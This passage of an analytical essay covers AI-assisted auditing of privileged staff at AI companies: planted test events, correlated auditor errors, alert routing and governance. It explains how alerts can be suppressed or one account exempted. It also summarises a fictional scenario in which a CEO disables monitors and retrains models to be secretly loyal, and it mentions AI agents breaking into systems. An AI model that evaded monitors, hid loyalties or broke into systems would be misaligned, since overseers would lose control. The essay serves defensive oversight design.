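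4. After a deadline, the tester reveals the plan and checks whether the alert reached the right person.

The fingerprint prevents a real thief from claiming afterwards that the theft was a test. It also prevents the tester from quietly dropping tests that went badly. The tester still has to trust the administrator not to warn the operators.

### Fake weapons at airports

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that adds pre-recorded images of bombs and guns to scans of real passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that about 34% of such images had a visual fault or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The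 share was 65% when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had added it to a bag. The 88% may therefore overstate how well screeners would find real weapons. A staged data theft could be similarly unrealistic if the "thief" copies an obviously valuable file and gives no reason.

In the US, undercover testers also try to carry fake weapons through airport checkpoints. *Aviation Security* (2019), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, compared tests by Transportation Security Administration (TSA) headquarters staff with tests that airports ran on their own screeners. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods studied. For checked luggage, the gap was small enough to meet TSA's standard. GAO saw likely reasons for the checkpoint gap in how some airports ran their tests. One airport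 hid its fake weapons in the same bag every time, and at another the official in charge of testing stood nearby.

A separate team of federal testers was more careful. It told the airport's security director just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word spreads quickly. A company could similarly keep its auditor's operators out of the planning, stage several events at once, and then change the method.

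Tests can also stop without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an earlier 2016 report with the same main title, found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the projected images in fiscal year 2013. At some of them, software problems had kept the feature off for long periods on new X-ray machines. TSA had no process to check that every airport had reported. Anyone testing an auditing system should treat a missing result as a failure until someone explains it.

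Planted events may also help the analysts who review alerts and otherwise see almost nothing but innocent cases. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters on a crowded screen. Adding screens that always contained a target raised the share of rare letters they found on the other screens from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, the added screens did not help students find a letter that never appeared on them. Staged database thefts might likewise not help analysts notice someone who alters a backup. Planted events might also lead analysts to accuse more innocent people. In one of the breast-screening simulations in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added targets led people to find more tumours but nearly tripled their false alarms.

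### Decoy files

Computer security teams similarly plant fake files or records that nobody needs for their work. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey, explains that any use of such a decoy is suspicious because it has no legitimate purpose. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to install decoys, including fake model weights.

Some evidence suggests that decoys can expose misconduct. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, they led to the detection of every loan the bankers referred to that lender. But decoys could be much less effective against real administrators. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) notes that nobody had measured how well decoys work against insiders, who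 probably know about them. An administrator may even have helped install them.

Innocent people also open decoys by accident. In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) calculate what happens if the system waits for two or three contacts before it reports someone. A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each of 500 administrators accidentally opens a decoy once every ten years on average. Reporting the first contact would flag about 48 innocent people a year. Waiting for a second would flag about two, but it would miss a thief who opened only one decoy.

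Some decoy files send a signal when someone opens them. If that signal goes to an outside tester, the tester can also use it to check the auditing system. When a decoy sends its signal but the auditing system sends no alert, the log is incomplete, the model misclassified the action, or the alert got lost.

### Delivery tests and judgement tests

A tester who finds an alert missing needs to know whether the model failed to raise it or someone suppressed it, because the two problems require different tests.

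A delivery test asks whether an alert that the model has already raised reaches its recipient. The tester can use an event so blatant that the model always flags it, or consult a tamper-evident record of the model's verdicts. If someone suppresses a share s of alerts at random, the chance that n tests reveal it is:

chance of losing at least one alert = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 5% of alerts are being suppressed, 50 planted tests have a 92% chance of revealing it. If only 1% are, 50 tests have about a 40% chance, and the tester would need 299 for a 95% chance. One missing alert is enough to start an investigation, since a working system should deliver them all.

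A judgement test checks whether the whole system recognises and reports misconduct, and its results are much noisier. An auditor with 90% recall misses about 5 of 50 staged thefts even when nobody has tampered with it. Suppressing 5% of its alerts lowers the effective recall to 85.5%, or about 7 misses. But an untampered auditor would miss 7 or more in about 23% of rounds. If the tester investigated only after 10 or more misses, which happens by chance in about 2% of rounds, they would have only an 18% chance of catching the suppression.

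The tester would need roughly 440 staged thefts to have a 90% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. They would also have to know beforehand that normal recall was exactly 90%.

The verdict record makes judgement tests far more useful because the tester can check whether each suspicious verdict produced an alert. The model should mark about 45 of the 50 staged thefts as suspicious, and checking those verdicts gives a 90% chance of catching the 5% suppression without any extra events. The tester can use the other five or so thefts to learn which kinds the model misses.

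### An exemption for one person

These calculations assume random suppression, but an operator who wants to protect a friend would suppress only that friend's alerts. If the tester picks 50 of a company's 500 administrator accounts at random, there is a 90% chance of missing the friend's. The other accounts would pass every delivery test and give normal results in judgement tests, however often the tester used them.

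The tests therefore have to use the exempted person's account, which in practice means testing everyone's account. Running staged logs through a copy of the model, as in the earlier test for secret loyalties, takes much less work. But it would miss an exemption in the live settings or in the system that delivers the alerts.

Suppose the tester stages three thefts under each of the 500 names. With 90% recall, a system with no hidden exemptions misses all three for a given person about once in a thousand times, so on average fewer than one account would look exempt by chance. A few more tests could show whether that account is really exempt. The full programme takes 1,500 staged thefts, so it would be sensible to start with the people who can change the auditor, since they are best able to exempt themselves. If there are five of them, the first round takes only 15 staged thefts.

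Using an administrator's account causes problems with or without their permission, though. A guilty administrator who is asked can refuse, or remove the exemption for the day. A tester who doesn't ask needs the power to impersonate any administrator, which is itself dangerous. The tester could instead insert false entries into the log feed, but this doesn't test whether the company records the real actions. Each method also leaves incriminating entries under an innocent person's name, so the sealed plan has to be available to clear that person.

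### A second auditor from another developer

A second auditing model can read the same logs all year, so nobody has to stage thefts under every administrator's name. If someone has edited the first auditor's settings or training to protect one administrator, a second model run by different people will probably still flag that person. Wheeler's second compiler helped for a similar reason. But a second model cannot read entries missing from both log feeds.

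If two auditors each miss 10% of thefts and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of thefts (10% × 10%). Recent tests suggest that leading models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

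Choosing models from different companies did not make them less likely to fail together. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. It averaged 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

Tests on other tasks point the same way, though the size of the effect varies:

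- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here meant disagreeing with most of 100 human readers, who often disagreed among themselves.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both failed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common.
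- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on calculation problems, and argued that combining models could still help.

None of these studies used access logs. The closest example is Flynt's test, in which eight of ten models wrongly blamed Chris. Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, 28 would have agreed on the wrong person.

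The effect of correlation on two auditors follows from this formula, where m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The table uses two correlations from Hossain and colleagues, 0.56 among the three leading models and 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. The miss rates are invented, and the first auditor always misses 10%.

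| Second auditor | Its miss rate | Correlation with the first | Thefts that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Another leading model | 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| Smaller open-weight model | 30% | 0.07 | 4% |

A second leading model would therefore catch about four of every ten thefts that the first one missed, instead of nine. A weaker model could be the better second auditor if its mistakes differ enough from the first model's, though it might also raise more false alarms.

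The developer's name is a poor guide to how different two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well their written outputs compressed together. Models whose outputs had less in common also tended to share fewer errors on ten other tests, but the relationship was fairly weak. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors directly, and again whenever a model changes.

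Planted events can help test whether two auditors' mistakes are correlated. If two auditors with 10% miss rates both miss the same three of 50 staged thefts, their mistakes are probably correlated. Three or more joint misses would happen only about 1% of the time if the mistakes were independent.

### Who should see the disagreements

Letting the models vote would waste much of what a second auditor adds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A correct minority answer helps only if someone can recognise that it is correct. If two auditors each have 90% recall and a correlation of 0.56, sending an alert only when both flag an event would lower recall to about 86%, while sending one when either flags it would raise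 recall to 94%.

In the company with a million sessions and ten malicious ones, a second leading model would catch about 0.4 more thefts a year on average. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag up to 1,000 more innocent sessions, and reviewing that many would take about 500 hours. That much review is hard to justify if the only aim is to correct the first model's ordinary mistakes. The stronger reason to use a second auditor is that it can reveal tampering with the first.

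For that purpose, the sessions that only the second auditor flagged have to go directly to someone who does not run the first auditor or answer to the people who do. If they went to the first auditor's operators, an operator who had exempted a friend could dismiss each disagreement about that friend as a false alarm. The reviewer needs to see the original session and both verdicts, and to sort the disagreements by account. A thousand false alarms spread over 500 administrators would average two each, so an account with 15 would stand out. The cause could be an exemption or just an unusual job, and the reviewer would have to read the sessions to find out.

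## Who appoints the auditor and who receives its alerts

The person who reads an auditing model's alerts also has a boss. Suppose the model flags an administrator for copying a director's mailbox at 23:00, and the administrator says the chief executive asked for it. The outcome depends less on the model than on who receives the alert and whether the chief executive can dismiss that person.

A company could give control of its auditing system to its security team, its board or a trust, an outside auditing firm, or a government body. The details vary, but power would typically fall like this:

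| Who runs the system | Who can change it | Who sees alerts about the operators | Who can dismiss the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | The team's own engineers | The head of security | The head of security or the chief executive |
| Board committee or trust | Engineers who answer to the committee | Committee members | The committee |
| Outside auditing firm | The firm's engineers | The firm's partners, then whoever the contract names | The firm, though the company can end the contract |
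| Government body | Officials or their contractors | Senior officials | Ministers, or the legislature if the law says so |

In all four cases the company's own staff still produce the logs, so whoever runs the auditor needs a way to check that the logs are complete.

### The security team

The security team knows the company's systems and can act within minutes. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about misuse of its models, and the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key. According to The Next Web, they had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of the problem and closed the access route the same day. A board committee or an outside firm could hardly have acted that fast.

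The same case counts against relying on the team alone, because the route had been open for several weeks and the warning came from outside. Anthropic also took eleven months to notice that the classifiers on its contractor platforms were off.

The main weakness of this arrangement is the reporting line. In the mailbox case, an analyst would take the alert to the head of security, who works for the chief executive. If the chief executive says it was a confidential personnel matter, the head of security has little to gain by asking for proof. The security team would also receive the alerts about its own members. A company can fix that by having a separate group audit the security team, but that group will usually work for the chief executive too.

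### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic asked an AI model to check what its managers were about to tell the public in a report on the risks of its models. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment (the danger that models act on aims their developers did not intend) misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew.

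Claude took 24 minutes. Its review, which fills about two pages of Anthropic's report, began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms, which The Next Web summarises:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
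- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account.

The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report and the review together.

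This is probably the closest public example of an AI auditing the judgement of a company's leaders. The model had read the messages, so it found omissions that no outside reader could have found. Publishing the criticisms embarrassed the company a little, which is some evidence of good faith.

Anthropic trained Claude, the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result, so an outsider cannot tell whether a harsher review would have appeared. Claude could object to the redaction of an incident but could not reverse it, and the incident stayed redacted. Claude was also checking a document against the company's records, which is a different job from looking for misconduct in access logs.

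Anthropic could make such a review more convincing with little effort by publishing a hash of the instructions in advance, promising to publish the model's first answer whatever it contains, and letting someone outside the company choose which channels the model reads.

### A board or a trust

Unlike a security team, a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. If the alert about the mailbox went straight to a committee of directors, they could ask the chief executive for an explanation and act if it was a bad one. The committee could also hire its own engineers to run the auditor, so that the security team could not change it.

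Directors work part-time, though, and a committee that received every alert would soon stop reading them. It could manage if it saw only the alerts about the five people who can change the auditor. The company in the earlier examples has 500 administrators and a million sessions a year, or about 2,000 sessions each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the committee would receive about ten false alerts a year, which would take five hours to review at half an hour each.

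A harder problem is that directors get most of their information from management, and some owe their seats to the chief executive. A trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is one attempt to get around this. Its members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

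On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the trust new powers over outside reviews. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the trust can request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise both the report and the company's conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

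The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time. Even an unused power may have some effect, because the staff who write the report know the trust could send it to a critic.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the trust, which have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers already pose.

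An outside review is required only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level. These powers all concern risk reports, and the policy does not entitle the trust to read access logs or receive alerts about staff.

### An outside firm, and the experiment in Gujarat

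An outside firm has specialists, a reputation to protect and income from other clients. The company's chief executive cannot order the firm's staff to close a case. But the firm knows the company can decline to renew its contract.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, which they picked at random, to a new one with several changes:

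- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the readings the auditors reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

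Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the problem with the old system was the incentives more than the auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of being caught might not visit the plant. Misconduct is also harder to measure twice than pollution, because two reviewers may honestly disagree about why somebody copied a mailbox. Planted test events could partly solve this problem.

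Who pays the auditing firm affects its incentive to report misconduct. As a rough example, suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for eight years. If reporting the chief executive carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, reporting would cost the firm $4 million on average. If a central fund guaranteed the firm's fees for all eight years, the cost would be close to zero.

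### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The dates implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will also form an internal safety team by the end of December, have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

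If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, this will resemble the old system in Gujarat. With six companies, it would not be hard to have them pay into a common fund instead, and have somebody independent of them assign the auditors by lot for fixed terms. There may be too few qualified firms for the draw to be very random, but even a draw among three would stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

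The commitments also concern models, not staff. The auditor is to "monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The internal controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The published wording does not mention administrators or executives, so an auditor could satisfy it without checking who can change a company's logs.

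### METR's reviews of Anthropic

At least one invited outside reviewer has been willing to disagree with an AI company in public. METR, the evaluation group that tested Anthropic's monitoring, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of its models' limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring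 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is relevant to who receives an auditor's results. The public report was accurate but incomplete, and it gave readers too favourable an impression, which only someone with the internal version could detect. The monitoring in question mostly covers AI agents, but a company could give a similarly flattering picture of how it audits its administrators.

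Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, under terms that METR expected to change.

The terms have since improved. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees, and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

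Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. But METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe which findings depended on the redacted material. The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

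In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that these arrangements amount to a check, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to give up the audit.

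METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. Anthropic's policy for formal outside reviews also excludes people who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with or in a relationship with an employee, but it does not exclude friends. Gyges seems right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and would mainly risk damage to its own reputation. That damage may be large now, while the arrangement is attracting attention, and smaller in a few years.

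### A government body

Bank supervision is also the best argument for a government auditor. A regulator can demand records by law, fine a company that withholds them, and keep investigating when the chief executive wants it to stop. It does not depend on the company's goodwill for its income. It is less clear what happens when officials are the ones with something to hide.

Two governments have used software to monitor public spending or public servants, with discouraging results. In February 2019 Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* on a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with Communist Party disciplinary bodies. It compared records from more than 150 government databases to find, for example, officials whose relatives had received suspicious payments or property. According to Chen, it had helped catch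 8,721 officials since 2012. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, and several places had switched it off, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua in Hunan province. One scientist on the project suggested that officials there might not feel comfortable with the technology.

Most of what outsiders know about Zero Trust comes from this one article, which relies heavily on people who had worked on the system. There is no published false positive rate, so readers can tell little from the 8,721 cases about how many honest officials it accused. Officials may also have had good reasons for turning it off. Chen's sources admitted that it explained its conclusions poorly, and a disciplinary official who still used it said that people had to verify its results. Even so, local governments could apparently shut down a system for detecting corruption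 in local government, and that mattered much more than a flaw in the model would have.

In Albania, the weak point was the agency behind the software. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that government tenders would be completely free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not given details of human oversight or addressed the risk of someone manipulating the system.

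Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella, software for preventing tender rigging, with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 the agency's director and her deputy went under house arrest while the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's contracts, not tampering with Diella. It is probably encouraging that the investigators were human prosecutors who did not work for the agency.

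### Whether a government evaluator is neutral

A related objection is that the US agencies that test AI models belong to the executive branch, so they have little reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to that branch's officials. Dillingham and colleagues do expect the agencies to look hard for secret loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, since either would threaten the executive branch.

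The executive branch can also encourage AI companies to make their models loyal to its officials. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. A company hoping for a contract or a quick approval might bias its model in officials' favour without being asked.

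The objection also applies to auditing administrators. Suppose an official persuades an engineer at an AI company to alter a model in the official's favour. If a government agency runs the auditing system, the alert about the engineer could go to one of the official's colleagues. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This makes the concern somewhat more concrete because it brings the testers closer to people with an interest in the tests, though it does not show that anyone has altered a result.

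Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving its former Office of Technology Assessment. The team would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress, and to the public where possible. Members of Congress have their own interests, but these differ from the president's, and the two parties watch each other. Dillingham and colleagues accept that Congress moves slowly, so they suggest that independent researchers start testing publicly available models in the meantime.

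### Alerts about the chief executive

None of the arrangements at AI companies described here clearly provides for auditing how senior executives use their power. METR and the new auditors examine models and the company's claims about them. Claude's review examined a report. The closest thing in Anthropic's policy is a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That review could reveal that the chief executive had skipped a required step, but probably not that he had asked someone to copy a mailbox.

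The policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry control or monitor their staff "up to and including the company's CEO", along with their most privileged technical employees, so that none of them can get around the rules on using models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own "eyes on everything" plan covers insiders, who could include the chief executive, but the policy does not say who would receive an alert about him.

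Anthropic has addressed a similar problem one level below the chief executive. If an employee reports the Responsible Scaling Officer for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy, at least one board member must receive the report. The policy's governance section has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, though Anthropic could easily add one and extend it to an auditing model's alerts.

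Executives seldom type commands themselves, so a routing rule has to account for orders they give to administrators. In the mailbox case, the log contains the administrator's name, but the chief executive may have given the order by phone. The company could require a written request from a named person before anyone opens a colleague's mailbox or exports a restricted database. The auditing system could then send any alert involving an executive's request to the security team, the board committee and an outside firm at the same time, so that no single recipient could close the case. An administrator who got such an order by phone would have good reason to insist on a written request, because otherwise the alert would include only the administrator's name.

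## How the auditing system can be used against the staff it watches

If the auditing system collects messages as well as commands, it may already hold a director's email. A chief executive who can query the system could then read that email without asking an administrator to copy the mailbox. Anyone with the same access could also search for staff who have contacted a union or complained to a regulator. Someone who abuses the system in this way has no reason to weaken it, since a better system would find more.

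Collecting only administrators' logs reduces this power but does not remove it. Administrators restore other people's mailboxes and move their files, so a full transcript of an administrator's session can contain a lot of information about everyone else.

### OpenAI's tool for finding leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a "special version" of ChatGPT to work out who has talked to the press (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*). When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, staff give the text to the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

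The auditing system would have plenty of staff messages to read. Former employees told Palazzolo (*The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*) that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used Slack to discuss their work.

The report relied on one unnamed person, and The Decoder includes no comment from OpenAI. It is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker or what makes this version special. OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that can search Slack messages and Google Docs, which could be used to find leakers. The report doesn't specify who may use the tool or whether anyone keeps a record of the searches.

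Finding the employees who opened every document behind a news article could narrow the search for its source to a few people. Suppose an article about a company of 3,000 people draws on three documents, and 150 people opened each one. If the three groups of readers were unrelated, an innocent employee would have a one in 8,000 chance of having opened all three, so the list of people who did would contain fewer than one innocent name on average. A real list would usually be longer, because people on the same project open the same documents. If the source learned the information in conversation instead of from the documents, everyone on the list could be innocent.

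### Thieves, leakers and whistleblowers

AI companies do have secrets worth stealing. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer after the company found a hidden recording device in a room where executives held highly confidential meetings (Compton and Casiano 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). These are allegations, and software that reads Slack would not have found the device. But a company that discovers a leak cannot tell at first whether the source was a spy or an employee who talked too freely. Searching the logs is also faster than questioning 150 people, and arguably less unpleasant for the innocent.

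A search for the source of a leak works equally well on a whistleblower. An employee who tells a reporter that the company is hiding a safety problem may leave the same trail as one who sells a product plan, because both opened a document whose contents later appeared outside the company.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a security breach from a safety disclosure. On October 1 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, the investigation began after a September article about the design of a new OpenAI model. The company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats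 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak, one of the three, says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). He says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

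None of these accounts mentions the leak-finding tool, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, that fear is relevant to auditing because outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them what official documents omit. Employees who expect an AI to trace every conversation may say less, so an auditing system could weaken one of the few checks on the people who run it.

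### The chief executive's insider investigation

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a more extreme abuse, in which an executive uses fear of insiders to get the monitoring switched off. The essay is a fictional scenario that draws heavily on Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, and is best read as an argument about which safeguards would fail.

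The story begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional company where AI does most of the research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon take over the company. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations, and he asks it whether he could make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. The main obstacle is a set of AI monitors that watch the development work and report suspicious activity to the security and alignment teams. The company set them up mainly to catch spies and hackers.

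The chief executive spends a month collecting administrative permissions. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he tells a few submissive employees that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats and needs the remaining access. With some monitors and logs temporarily disabled, copies of his private model retrain the company's AIs on corrupted data. The next generation appears to follow the company's published rules but serves him. By the time the government sets up a committee to oversee the company, it is too late to stop him.

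The scenario depends on four stated assumptions:

1. Developers can give AI models the goals they intend.
2. Nobody can reliably check what goals a model has, or institutions fail to carry out the checks.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead, so rivals cannot stop the plot.
4. The chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

AI Futures Project admits some tension between the first two, since a developer who cannot check a model's goals can hardly be sure it set them. It also thinks the first may well be false. Its team members guess that, if AI itself does not take over, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is somewhere from 2% to 20%, depending on the member. Those guesses include other ways this could happen besides the one described here.

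The auditing part of the story doesn't need all four assumptions, only a boss who cites a secret investigation and employees who do as he asks. Both could exist at a company with no advanced AI. Staff may not find the request strange, because insider investigations often have good reasons for secrecy. The plot would be harder to carry out if every change to the monitoring needed two approvals and alerted someone outside the company. The essay concedes that a more mature organisation might have had better security, including limits on the chief executive's own access.

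The essay's main remedy is tamper-proof oversight of all employees at leading AI companies, in place by the time models can hide their goals and pass them on to their successors. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system, for example because it has many independent layers. The essay also suggests making each company's internal models follow the company's published rules, so that nobody has a private model that will help with anything.

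Applying the oversight to everyone, including the chief executive, seems right. Keeping the system partly secret from everyone is more doubtful, because people need to notice when it breaks. Anthropic's faulty training-data filters lasted as long as they did partly because teams misunderstood them. It may be enough that no single person can change or switch off the whole system, even if a few people understand it.

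Monitoring all employees also creates more data that someone could misuse, so the remedy needs limits on queries too. A simple rule that insider investigations may add monitoring but never turn any off would have blocked this plot early. If the suspect helps run the monitoring, investigators can instead send a separate copy of the logs to an outside recipient.

### Workplace monitoring law in December 2026

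The European Union's AI Act classifies AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as "high-risk". A model that judges administrators' conduct probably qualifies, though a company might argue that the model's purpose is to protect computers. Employers that use a high-risk system will have to inform workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs.

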